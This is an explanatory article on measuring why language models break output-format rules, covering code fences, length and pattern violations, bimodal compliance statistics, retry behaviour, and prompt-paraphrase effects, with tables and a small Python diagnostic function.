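The 21 formats included `\boxed{}`, the usual way to mark a final answer in mathematics, and `\boxed[]`, which differs only in the shape of the brackets. GPT-4.1 and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3 235B both scored 100% on `\boxed{}`. On `\boxed[]`, GPT-4.1 scored 53% and Qwen3 scored 73%, even though Zhang and colleagues included an example of the correct form in the prompt. They suggest that models memorize particular formats in post-training and don't learn a general ability to follow whatever format a prompt describes.

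Square brackets alone aren't difficult, since 43 of Parikh's 44 models could put a word in them. Models seem to have trouble with `\boxed[]` because it is so close to a form they have produced many times in training. If so, a slight change to a familiar format could be harder to follow than a completely new format. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because Parikh asked for a single word and Zhang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

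*FIREBENCH* tested three models in both reasoning and non-reasoning versions, and the reasoning version of each scored lower on format. The difference was 25.7 points for Qwen3 235B but only one or two points for GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2.

Models also have some trouble with formats that are completely new to them. Masciari, Orlando and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?*, tested one such format, a compact data notation called TOON. They included its rules in the prompt and scored each reply on whether it parsed and how many of the required fields it contained. The models produced correct TOON less often than correct JSON, XML or YAML, and the difference was smaller for larger models.

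But a familiar notation doesn't guarantee compliance. In *The Format Tax*, the compliance rate was 46.5% for Markdown, the light markup that chat models use for headings and lists, compared with 65.0% for JSON. Language models write Markdown constantly, so they may have less trouble with the notation than with the particular layout a prompt specifies, when their training has taught them other layouts.

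### Extra text around correct JSON

Some of the remaining gap comes from code fences around the JSON rather than the JSON itself. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*, the test with doctors' notes, covered five models that ran on a laptop. It gave each model five notes and a JSON structure to fill in, and scored the replies strictly. Mistral always returned bare JSON, DeepSeek and Phi always added a code fence, and gpt-oss-20b occasionally added one. Only Llama 3.2 got the structure itself wrong, leaving out several commas in two of its replies.

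Most of this gap would disappear under lenient scoring. A program that removed the fences could read the replies from DeepSeek and Phi, and only the two broken replies from Llama 3.2 would still fail. DeepSeek and Phi, which never passed under strict scoring, would then do better than Llama 3.2, which sometimes did.

The prompt may also have contributed. It told the models not to deviate from the structure provided, but it didn't mention code fences. The structure, as printed, has a stray comma and lacks a closing brace, so a model that copied it exactly would have returned invalid JSON.

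Five replies per model are too few for a reliable rate, since a model that complied 70% of the time would still comply in all five about one time in six. The consistent difference between Mistral and the two models that always added a fence is unlikely to be chance, but there are too few replies to rank the models more finely. The researchers had already dropped Medllama2, a medical model that replied in conversational prose instead of JSON, so the models they originally considered differed even more than these five.

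## Deciding whether models fall into two groups

Compliance rates are bimodal when their histogram has two peaks, here with many models near 0%, many near 100% and few in between. The two peaks may reflect two kinds of model, one that follows formats and one that doesn't, but small, gradual differences between models or the design of the test can also produce them.

### What a study has to report

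Counts at the two ends aren't enough to establish two peaks. For example, a panel of 70 models might have 44 below 10%, six above 90% and 20 in between, which is roughly what Alhumud and colleagues reported. If there were no second peak, and a model above 10% were equally likely to land anywhere from there to 100%, an average of about three of those 26 models would be above 90%. Six or more would still be there about 6% of the time, so these counts only hint at a second peak. A histogram of all the models would show where the other 20 are.

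Readers also need the number of prompts, the number of repeats and an interval for each rate. The textbook interval, a rate plus or minus a margin, has zero width at 0% and 100%, where many of these rates fall. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. If a model passes all $n$ attempts, its 95% Wilson interval runs from $n/(n+3.84)$ to 100%. The lower end is 57% for five attempts, 84% for 20 and 98% for 210. A model that fails all 20 attempts could have a true rate of up to 16%, so 20 attempts aren't enough to show that its true rate is below 10%.

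That formula assumes independent attempts, and repeats of the same prompt aren't independent. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed or failed 79.7% of the problems all five times. Treating all 495 runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. The correction factor is

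$$\sqrt{1 + (R-1)\rho}$$

where $R$ is the number of repeats and $\rho$ is the correlation between repeats of one problem. With five repeats and the median $\rho$ of 0.744, it comes to 2.0. For performance on the same 99 problems, the error went the other way, and the intervals were about twice as wide as necessary.

Zhou and colleagues recommend running two or three repeats as a pilot, then spending the rest of the budget on more problems. In their data, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's interval by at most 14%. They tested code at a temperature of 0.3, so the figures for formats may differ, but the method still applies.

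### Why repeated attempts matter

If each model attempts a prompt only once, a histogram of their pass rates on that prompt can only show 0% and 100%, whatever the models are like. This applies to each of the 20 tests by Young and colleagues. Averaging over many prompts allows rates in between but doesn't show how reliably a model passes any particular prompt.

Repeating a task can show that a model succeeds only some of the time, which a single attempt cannot show. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking work, includes a set of 25 tasks that four models attempted eight times each. In 61 of the 100 combinations of model and task, between one and seven of the eight attempts succeeded.

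The repeats are informative only at a temperature above 0. Zhou and colleagues point out that the variation between repeats shrinks towards zero as the temperature does. Some variation may remain even at temperature 0, because parallel hardware and the grouping of requests can change a reply, as Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*.

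### How a small preference becomes a large gap

A language model gives each possible next token a score. The software divides the scores by the temperature $T$, and a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of the result. Suppose a reply can open with only a brace or a code fence, with scores $s_b$ and $s_f$. The probability of the brace is

$$P(\text{brace}) = \frac{e^{s_b/T}}{e^{s_b/T} + e^{s_f/T}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}, \qquad d = s_b - s_f$$

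Only the gap $d$ between the scores matters, and a lower temperature magnifies it.

| Score gap $d$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.2$ | $T = 0$ (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 99.995% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 62% | 100% |
| −0.1 | 48% | 38% | 0% |
| −2 | 12% | 0.005% | 0% |

The two middle rows could describe nearly identical models. At temperature 1 they open with a brace about equally often, but at temperature 0 one always does and the other never does. If only replies that open with a brace can comply, a test at temperature 0 would put these models at opposite ends of the histogram.

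In practice $d$ varies from prompt to prompt, which makes the step more gradual. At temperature 0, a model's rate is the share of prompts for which $d$ is positive. Suppose $d$ is normally distributed across prompts with a mean of 0.1. The model then outputs the brace on 52% of prompts if the standard deviation is 2, and on 98% if it is 0.05. The step therefore stays sharp when the prompts are very similar, as they may be in a benchmark that fills one template with different numbers.

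### One continuous population can have two peaks

The same effect can shape the histogram of a whole panel. The log-odds of a rate $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. In the brace example, the log-odds are exactly $d/T$. If $d$ is normally distributed across models for some prompt, so are the log-odds, and the rates have what statisticians call a logit-normal distribution. Holmes, Arps and Reale (2026), in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution*, give its density, which for log-odds centered on zero is

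$$f(p) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\,p(1-p)} \exp\left(-\frac{[\ln(p/(1-p))]^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the log-odds. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for a peak or a trough:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sigma^2(2p-1)$$

Both sides are zero at $p = 1/2$, where the left side has slope 4 and the right side has slope $2\sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2$ is at most 2, the two sides meet only at that point, which is the single peak. If $\sigma^2$ is greater than 2, they also meet at two other points, which are peaks, and $p = 1/2$ becomes the trough between them. Vila, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this result in *Unit-log-symmetric models*, with the change from one peak to two at a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$.

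The table applies this to an invented population of models in which $d$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Temperature | SD of log-odds | Peaks | Models below 10% | Models from 10% to 90% | Models above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | one | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | two | 14% | 73% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 5 | two | 33% | 34% | 33% |

Every row shows the same models, all of one kind. The middle row already has two peaks, near 2% and 98%, although most models are still between 10% and 90%.

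The variance threshold of 2 is for log-odds that are normally distributed around zero. If the average model is well above or below 50%, a second peak needs more variance. The threshold also doesn't apply to other distributions. Northrup and Gerber (2018), in *A comment on priors for Bayesian occupancy models*, point out that log-odds with a standard logistic distribution give a flat distribution of rates, even though their variance is about 3.3. Vila and colleagues show that with the heavier-tailed Student-t distribution, the density rises without limit as the rate approaches 0% or 100%.

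Plotting the log-odds as well as the rates helps show whether there are two kinds of model. Two clusters of log-odds would be better evidence of this than two clusters of rates, because a single normal distribution has only one peak, however wide it is. The log-odds plot needs many attempts per model and a temperature above 0, since a measured rate of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds.

### Requirements multiply

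A format often combines several rules, and a reply has to follow all of them. If a model follows each of $k$ independent rules with probability $r$, it follows them all with probability $r^k$.

| Rate for each rule | All of 10 rules | All of 80 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 45% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.02% |
| 70% | 3% | 0% |

If a reply must follow all ten rules to pass, a gap of 29 points per rule between the best and worst model grows to 88 points, and the model at 90% per rule looks poor. With enough rules, every model fails and the gap closes. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that none of its five models produced a perfect reply when given 80 instructions at once. So the number of rules in a test partly determines whether its models seem to fall into two groups.

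Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured compounding directly in 15 models at temperature 0, with one to 12 rules per prompt. The share of replies that met every rule fell below 50% at seven rules for GPT-5.5, the best model, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15. On average, models given eight rules met each rule 40.7% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time.

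That 5.7% is much higher than the formula seems to predict, since $0.407^8$ is less than 0.1%. Averaging over different models probably explains much of the difference. Suppose one model meets each rule 90% of the time and another 10%. Applying the formula to their average of 50% gives $0.5^8$, or 0.4%. But the first model meets all eight rules 43% of the time and the second almost never, for an average of about 22%. The formula therefore has to be applied to each model separately.

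Failures of different rules were roughly independent in Vasileva's data. The average correlation between failures of two rules was 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rules always fail together. The exceptions were mostly rules that depended on the same feature of the reply. For example, a wrong sentence count broke every rule that used the count.

Output formats have many such shared features. Under strict scoring, for example, a code fence makes every check on the fields inside it fail at once. If ten rules each pass 90% of the time and only fail together, the overall pass rate is 90% rather than 35%. Rules can also conflict, as when a summary must cover five points in 40 characters. The overall rate can then be lower than the formula predicts.

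### Testing for more than one peak

The standard test for more than one peak is the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, introduced. It uses the cumulative curve $F_n(x)$, the share of the $n$ models with a rate of $x$ or less. If a distribution has one peak, its cumulative curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the observed curve and the closest curve $G$ of that shape:

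$$D = \min_{G} \max_x |F_n(x) - G(x)|$$

MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2015) explains that $D$ can't exceed 1/4 and comes close to it when the values form two tight clusters of similar size. To get a p-value, the software compares $D$ with the dips of many random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution. The uniform distribution counts as having one peak, and in large samples it is the hardest one-peaked distribution to tell apart from one with two peaks.

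The test can easily miss two real groups in a panel of a few dozen models. In the examples for the R package that runs the test, Maechler draws 50 values from each of two normal distributions whose means are three standard deviations apart. Even with those 100 values, the test result usually isn't significant.

Coarse data cause the opposite error. Another of Maechler's examples has four values, two zeros and two ones, and its p-value is 0. Four models that each tried one prompt once could produce the same values. More generally, the dip is at least half the share of models in the second-largest group of tied values. If 20 of 60 models score exactly 0% and 15 score exactly 100%, the dip is at least 0.125, far above the usual value for uniform samples of 60. We can't determine from the p-value whether the ties reflect the models or the temperature.

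Related models are another problem because the test assumes independent observations, according to R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*. Panels often include several versions of one model, and about 60% of the models that Alhumud and colleagues counted came from three developers. Suppose a panel has 12 families of five models each, and models in a family always have the same rate. The 60 values have the same dip, $D$, as the 12 family values, but the software bases the p-value on $\sqrt{n}\,D$, which is 2.2 times as large for 60 values. A result that isn't significant for 12 models can therefore look significant for 60. A simple check is to repeat the test with one model from each family, although that leaves even fewer models.

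Even a sound rejection of unimodality shows only that the distribution has more than one peak. As the logit-normal example shows, this can happen even when there aren't two kinds of model.

### Splitting the variance between model, prompt and repeat

A variance split measures how much of the variation comes from each source, without assuming any groups. The table below uses invented data. Three models answer each of three prompts ten times at a temperature above 0, and each cell gives the number of replies that comply with the format.

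| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 9 | 8 | 90% |
| Model B | 9 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| Model C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| **Prompt's rate** | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% |

Score each reply 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Half of the replies pass, so the total variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. It has four parts:

- **Model:** the average squared distance of the models' rates from 50%, which is $(0.4^2 + 0 + 0.4^2)/3 = 0.107$, or 43% of the total.
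- **Prompt:** the same calculation for the prompts' rates, $(0.2^2 + 0 + 0.2^2)/3 = 0.027$, or 11%.
- **Model and prompt together:** what remains in each cell after adding the model's and the prompt's distances from 50%. For model B on prompt 1, the sum predicts 70% and the actual rate is 90%, so 0.2 remains. The average square over the nine cells is 0.013, or 5%.
- **Repeat:** the average of $p(1-p)$ over the cells, where $p$ is the cell's rate. This is 0.103, or 41%.

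The model accounts for the largest share of the variation, but the models' compliance rates are evenly spaced and don't form two groups. Model B complies 50% of the time overall, but nearly always on prompt 1 and hardly ever on prompt 3. If temperature 0 made each model always give its more common outcome on each prompt, model A would score 100% and model C 0%, and repeats would no longer vary.

One attempt per cell isn't enough to separate the last two parts. If model B fails on prompt 3, it may handle that prompt badly, or it may have failed by chance. "Prompt" can also cover both the task and its wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates these by testing several variants of each task.

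These percentages describe the nine cells in the table. Estimating the split for other models and prompts requires correcting for the small sample, which a mixed-effects model does automatically. Haase and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model to replies from 12 language models that listed uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 replies to each. The choice of language model explained 41% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and the prompt explained 36%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 51% and 4%, so a split for one outcome may not apply to another.

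The split also depends on which models are in the panel. Removing model B from the invented table would raise the model's share from 43% to 64%, even though the other two models' replies would stay the same.

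## Finding out which requirement a failing model breaks

A compliance rate measures how often a model fails but not which requirement it breaks, and the remedy depends on the requirement. A program can strip a code fence, but it can't shorten a summary without changing the content. Even a rough breakdown of failures may not identify the cause. Singh and colleagues report that 13.2% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies to the Wikipedia records failed to parse, nearly all of that model's failures. The cause could have been a code fence, a missing brace or a reply that hit the length limit.

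Verma provides a much finer breakdown, based on 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026.

### Three steps, with up to three retries

In each run, the model works through one question in three steps. It first lists the people, places and other entities in the question and gives each an identifier, such as `manchester_united`. It then lists facts about them, with a short note on coverage. Finally, it answers the question and states its confidence. The questions come from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and FinanceBench, which covers company finances.

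The output format is specified only in each step's prompt, which includes that step's schema and asks for "no markdown code fences, no prose, no explanation". Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, validates each reply against the full schema. If a reply fails, it goes back to the model with the error message for another attempt, up to three times. If the fourth attempt also fails, the run ends.

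Retries count as attempts, so models that fail often contribute more of the data. Claude Haiku 4.5 made about eight attempts per run, and Claude Opus 4.8 made about three.

### How the classifier labels a failure

Verma's classifier gives each failed attempt one main label. It starts with the raw text and checks for three faults in this order:

1. **Fence:** the reply opens with triple backticks.
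2. **Introduction:** at least 20 characters of prose come before the object.
3. **Schema echo:** the reply parses as an object, and its top-level keys include at least two schema keywords, such as `properties` and `required`.

If none of these applies, the label comes from Pydantic's error, such as text that is too long or an identifier that doesn't match the required pattern. If there are several errors, the most common type determines the label.

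The classifier checks for wrappers and echoes before it checks Pydantic's errors, because Pydantic reports only their consequences. An earlier version checked Pydantic's errors first and labeled echoes as missing fields and introductions as parse errors. Verma noticed this while labeling replies by hand and reversed the order.

The drawback is that a fence takes precedence over any error inside it. If a model put the watch review in a fence and also wrote a 54-character summary, the main label would show only the fence.

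To check the classifier, Verma labeled 100 more failures without seeing its labels and agreed with it on 69. Agreement was 34 out of 40 for fences but only 12 out of 30 for length. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, Verma couldn't confirm by eye that a text was too long, and the screen cut out the middle of long replies. A program that counts characters is more reliable for judging length. The larger weakness is that Verma, the only person who checked the labels, had also written the classifier.

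The classifier labeled 681 of the study's 1,126 failures as fences, 263 as length violations, 126 as pattern violations and 38 as schema echoes. The remaining 18 had other labels.

### Similar failure rates, different faults

The table shows each model's results under the original schema and prompt.

| Model | Attempts | Failed | Most common fault | Share of its failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 66.1% | fence | 72.9% |
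| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 21.4% | fence | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 16.0% | schema echo | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 15.7% | length | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 242 | 13.6% | pattern | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 266 | 5.3% | pattern | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 4.9% | length | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 266 | 4.1% | pattern | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 3.5% | pattern | 88.9% |

GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini each failed between 14% and 16% of the time, and we can't reliably rank them because their confidence intervals overlap. But they failed for different reasons. GPT-4o mostly returned the schema instead of data, Sonnet 4.6 wrote too much, and GPT-4o mini wrote identifiers that didn't match the pattern. Someone who saw only the failure rates might try the same fix on all three, which would probably help at most one.

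The most common fault also depends on the task. Sonnet 5 failed 21.6% of the time on HotpotQA and 21.1% on FinanceBench. Fences made up 81.4% of its failures on HotpotQA but only 25.0% on FinanceBench, where length violations were the most common fault.

These results cover two companies' models and one author's schemas, so they don't show how common each fault is elsewhere. Four models ran at temperature 0, and the other five ran at their providers' defaults. Haiku accounts for 878 of the 1,126 failures, and without it the overall failure rate drops from 28.2% to 9.3%. The last column is based on very few failures for the best models, such as nine for GPT-5.6 Sol.

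The test also measures the models without schema enforcement, so it doesn't show the best results a developer could get from them. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), schema enforcement has been available for Haiku 4.5 since December 2025.

### Habit or inability?

All 475 of Haiku 4.5's first attempts opened with a code fence and failed. Sonnet 4.6 produced no fences in 502 attempts, including some under an altered schema, and Opus 4.8 produced none in 265. All three models come from the same company, and their prompts contained the same ban on fences. Haiku and Sonnet both ran at temperature 0, so temperature can't explain the difference between them.

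Haiku's later attempts show that it could leave out the fence. The totals for attempts 3 and 4 below follow from Verma's other figures.

| Attempt | Replies | Passed | Failed with a fence | Failed without a fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 0 | 475 | 0 |
| 2 | 475 | 240 | 165 | 70 |
| 3 | 235 | 91 | 0 | 144 |
| 4 | 144 | 120 | 0 | 24 |

After one error message, 310 of 475 replies had no fence, and after two, no reply had one. Haiku can therefore write a bare JSON object. The fence seems to be its default way to open a reply that contains JSON. The ban in the prompt didn't override that default, but rejecting a reply and sending an error message usually did.

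Chance is unlikely to explain the drop in the fence rate. The 475 first attempts covered only 68 different questions, but even if we count each question once, the 95% Wilson interval for the first-attempt rate starts above 94%, compared with a rate of 35% on the second attempt.

It's less clear whether the error message made the difference, because every retry included it. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared real error feedback with a placebo in small models that write code. The real feedback raised the pass rate by at most 2.6 points over the placebo, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A plain request to try again might also have removed Haiku's fences.

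Nor does the 100% rate show that the habit is strong, because temperature 0 can turn a slight preference into a constant one.

*Less Is More* reports similar behavior in small models. Adding "No markdown, no code fences" to the prompt cut their share of fenced replies from more than half to about 20–30%, so the ban worked better for them than for Haiku.

Opus 4.8 seems to fail differently. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields, such as `requireUnique`, when calling a file-editing tool. The edits Ronacher inspected were correct, but the extra fields made the calls invalid. Older Claude models didn't do this. In one user's long session, Opus failed this way about 20% of the time, but Ronacher couldn't reproduce the fault with a single fresh request.

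Verma's test would have missed this fault because its validator ignored extra fields. Opus's low failure rate therefore applies only to the rules the validator enforced.

Habit explains length violations less well. Vasileva scored each rule twice, once as pass or fail and once with credit for near misses. On the rule that every word must fall within a range of lengths, the score with partial credit was 50 points higher, so models often came close but failed. On the rule requiring a JSON structure, the difference was only 0.2 points.

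Models are also poor at counting. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025), 11 models counted Chinese characters with 99% accuracy when the text had one character and 10% accuracy when it had ten. A model can stay under a 250-character limit without an exact count, but it has to estimate the length of its text. Haiku still passed on 120 of the 144 fourth attempts that followed a length error on the third, so it could often shorten a text once the error message identified the problem.

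### Faults hidden by a fence

When Verma stripped the fences from all 681 fenced replies and validated the contents, 48.0% passed. The other 354 broke another rule, and in 327 of them that rule was a length limit. A second fault appeared in 9.8% of Sonnet 5's fenced replies, compared with 54.7% of Haiku's.

Haiku's hidden faults were mostly in the second step. Without the fences, its first attempts would have passed 144 of 166 times in the first step, 21 of 166 in the second and 96 of 143 in the third. The second step has the tightest text limit, 250 characters for the note on coverage, which may explain its lower pass rate.

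The error message for a fenced reply reports only invalid JSON, even if the text inside is also too long. Of the 1,101 retry messages in the study, 354 reported only a parse error even though the object inside the fence was also faulty.

This can make the history of a run misleading. In the 24 cases where Haiku used up all its attempts, its first reply had already broken the length limit. In 23 of them, Haiku saw the length error only once, just before its last attempt. All of Haiku's failures on the third and fourth attempts were for length, so someone reading the log could wrongly conclude that one problem had replaced another.

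Removing the fence before validation would have put the length error in the first message. That might have prevented some of these failures, but Verma didn't test it. When a retry message doesn't mention the real fault, the model has to find it without help. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a program passed the one visible test but failed a hidden one, so the model never got an error message to act on.

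Hidden faults can also distort comparisons between prompts. Verma tried two other prompts with Haiku on HotpotQA. One banned fences in much stronger terms, and the other added an example of a correct reply and an incorrect one.

| Share of all attempts | Standard prompt | Stronger ban | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 64.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| Had a fence | 49.0% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Labeled as a length violation | 14.4% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
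| Broke a length limit, including inside a fence | 37.8% | 30.2% | 36.9% |

With the examples, Haiku exceeded the length limits about as often as before, as the last row shows. The count in the third row rose because fewer outputs had fences, so more of the length violations got their own label, not because Haiku wrote longer texts.

The percentages include retries, which makes it harder to see how the prompts affected first replies. Every first reply under the standard prompt had a fence, but with examples in the prompt, at least half had none. In that condition, 88 replies passed, each completing a different step, so there were at least 88 first replies, and only 44 replies in total had a fence.

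This suggests a different prompt can weaken the habit, but the test was small, with 30 runs per new prompt. Those runs took place after the standard runs had finished, and the questions weren't matched. Verma therefore draws no conclusion about which prompt is better.

*Darmok* (2026), a study of AI systems that solve cryptic crosswords, shows a similar distortion in measured accuracy. A shorter output format seemed to lower Claude's accuracy from 79.5% to 74.7%, or by 22 answers out of 463. But Claude had made 30 small syntax errors in that format, such as an extra comma or a missing brace. A more lenient parser recovered 29 acceptable answers, more than the 22 that seemed to be lost.

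### Changing the schema to test a cause

A label shows which rule a model broke, but the rule itself may be part of the problem. Most of Sonnet 4.6's length violations were narrow misses. Its overlong coverage notes had 251 to 315 characters, where the limit was 250, and its overlong answers had 417 to 500, where the limit was 400.

Verma raised the limits and validated the same 178 saved replies again. All 18 replies that had failed for length now passed, and the total number of failures fell from 28 to 10. Since the replies hadn't changed, the new limits must have caused the improvement. In 324 new attempts under the higher limits, Sonnet 4.6 failed 7.4% of the time and never for length. The original limits may still be right for an application that has room for only 250 characters.

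The label "pattern violation" can cover two separate faults. Identifiers had to match `^[a-z][a-z0-9_]{2,30}$`, which requires a lowercase letter followed by 2 to 30 lowercase letters, digits or underscores. A GPT-5.6 model used `888_7th_avenue` for a street address, which breaks the pattern because it starts with a digit. A 32-character identifier would get the same label for being too long.

For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Verma then allowed identifiers to start with a digit but kept the maximum length. Invalid identifiers that started with a digit fell from four to none, while ones that were too long rose from four to ten. These counts are too small to measure an effect, but allowing a leading digit clearly doesn't fix an identifier that is too long.

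A single schema keyword can trigger a schema echo. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on extracting data from government forms. Some small models gave malformed replies 2–3% of the time with simple schemas, but 68–69% of the time with schemas that used `$defs`, a keyword for defining part of a schema once and referring to it elsewhere. When the researchers replaced each reference with the definition itself, Qwen3-VL 2B's accuracy on the affected forms rose from 27.4% to 91.8%.

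That explanation doesn't seem to work for GPT-4o. All 29 of its schema echoes in Verma's study came in the third step, whose schema is the only one of the three without nested objects, so Pydantic would have had no reason to use `$defs` there. Two models can make the same visible mistake for different reasons, so a fix that works for one may not help the other.

### A procedure for diagnosing failed replies

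These steps can help narrow down the cause of a model's failures:

1. Save each raw reply with its prompt, attempt number and the reason the model stopped. One of Sonnet 5's replies was empty after using all 4,096 tokens it was allowed. It had probably run out of room before starting its answer, but Verma hadn't saved the stop reason and couldn't confirm this.
2. Set aside empty and cut-off replies. They may need a higher token limit rather than a different prompt.
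3. Separate the JSON object from any text around it. Record the extra text as one fault, then check the object for others.
4. Check whether the prompt stated each broken rule. Verma's first prompts left out one rule, a pattern for the identifiers in the final answer, and GPT-4o mini's only incomplete run failed on it.
5. Measure how far each reply missed the requirement. A summary that is 5% too long may call for a different fix from one that is twice the limit.
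6. Change one thing at a time. If you suspect a limit, validate the saved replies against a looser schema before generating new ones. If you suspect a habit, see whether the model complies after an error message.
7. Count the faults separately for each model and step, and keep first attempts apart from retries.

This Python function handles the third step for formats that require a JSON object:

~~~python
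import json

def diagnose(reply, check):
    start = reply.find("{")
    if start == -1:
        return reply.strip(), ["no JSON object"]
    try:
        obj, end = json.JSONDecoder().raw_decode(reply, start)
    except ValueError:
        return reply[:start].strip(), ["broken JSON"]
    extra = (reply[:start] + reply[end:]).strip()
    if "properties" in obj:
        return extra, ["schema echo"]
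    return extra, check(obj)
~~~

Here `check` is any function that lists the schema rules an object breaks. The code returns the text outside the object and the faults inside it, and both are empty for a valid reply. For a fenced watch review with a 54-character summary, it returns both the fence and the length violation. The code needs a different test for schema echoes if the data has a field called `properties`, and it can misread a reply whose introduction contains a brace.

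## Testing whether the wording of the prompt is the cause

A prompt is one of many ways to word a request, and it may suit some models better than others, so giving every model the same prompt isn't necessarily a fair comparison. If a different sentence in Parikh's test would have ranked the 44 models differently, part of the gap comes from how each model responded to the original wording.

Testing this means keeping the task, the inputs and the required format fixed, writing the request in several ways, and sending every wording to every model. Repeating each wording on each model helps separate the effect of rewording from ordinary variation between runs. If a wording raises or lowers all the models' scores together, the prompt is easier or harder, and the gap is still a difference between models. If the models' ranking changes with the wording, no single prompt can establish how they rank.

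### Eight models and four wordings

*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) reports this test on eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models sorted 4,000 short news items into four categories. Each reply had to be a JSON object with exactly three fields: the category, a short passage copied from the item, and three copied words or phrases that pointed to the category. Maiti and Chowdhury wrote a base prompt and three paraphrases, none with a worked example, and ran each three times on every item at temperature 0.2, for a total of 48,000 replies per model.

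The table shows the share of replies from which a program could extract a valid JSON object, which is a lenient rule.

| Model | Base prompt | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| LFM2 | 97.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.1% |
| Falcon3 | 96.8% | 95.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Mistral | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% |
| Granite 3.3 | 97.3% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% |
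| Qwen2.5 | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3 | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% |
| Olmo 3 | 38.2% | 28.9% | 88.6% | 14.1% |

Qwen2.5 was 70 points ahead of Llama 3 under paraphrase 2 but 65 points behind under paraphrase 3. Someone who had tried only one of these prompts would have concluded that whichever model was ahead follows formats and the other doesn't.

Swings this large can't be due to chance. When Maiti and Chowdhury ran the base prompt three times, Qwen2.5 returned extractable JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of the items, and Llama 3 did so for 89.8%. However, a temperature of 0.2 magnifies small preferences, so a paraphrase could cause a large swing even if it changed the model's preferences only slightly.

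We can split the variation among the 32 rates in the table as we did for the invented data, leaving out repeats. The model accounts for 51% of it, the wording for 8%, and the combination of the two for 41%. So the wordings didn't differ much in how well they worked on average, but how well each one worked depended a lot on the model.

The models usually still did the task when they got the format wrong. Maiti and Chowdhury looked for a category label anywhere in the reply, even if the JSON was malformed. Qwen2.5 gave the same label under the base prompt and a paraphrase for 94% to 95% of items, and Llama 3 did so for 83% to 94%.

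Olmo 3 is the exception, with agreement of only 20% to 35%. But its labels were stable across three runs of the base prompt for 34.0% of items, and it returned JSON in all three runs for nearly the same share (34.7%). This suggests that many of its other replies contained no label the program could find, rather than a different label.

### Two paraphrases left out a word

Maiti and Chowdhury intended all four prompts to specify the same output, but the prompts in their appendix differ in a way they don't discuss. The base prompt and paraphrase 2 call the field for the three copied phrases "a list", while paraphrases 1 and 3 only require the field to contain three distinct substrings.

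Those are exactly the two prompts under which Qwen2.5 collapsed. In the one failure that Maiti and Chowdhury print, from paraphrase 1, Qwen2.5 wrote the three phrases without the square brackets that make a JSON list:

~~~text
"trigger_terms": "Ryder Cup", "US", "golf"
~~~

This suggests that much of Qwen2.5's drop came from the prompt not saying that the field should be a list, rather than from a harmless change of phrasing. Olmo 3 also did better under both prompts that included the word. The other models mostly wrote valid JSON without the word, so they still differ from Qwen2.5 in how well they fill in a detail the prompt leaves out.

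The explanation doesn't fit Llama 3, which did well under paraphrase 3 and badly under paraphrase 2. With only four prompts, it's easy to find some feature that matches a model's two good results. A simple test would be to add "a list of" to paraphrases 1 and 3 and run them again.

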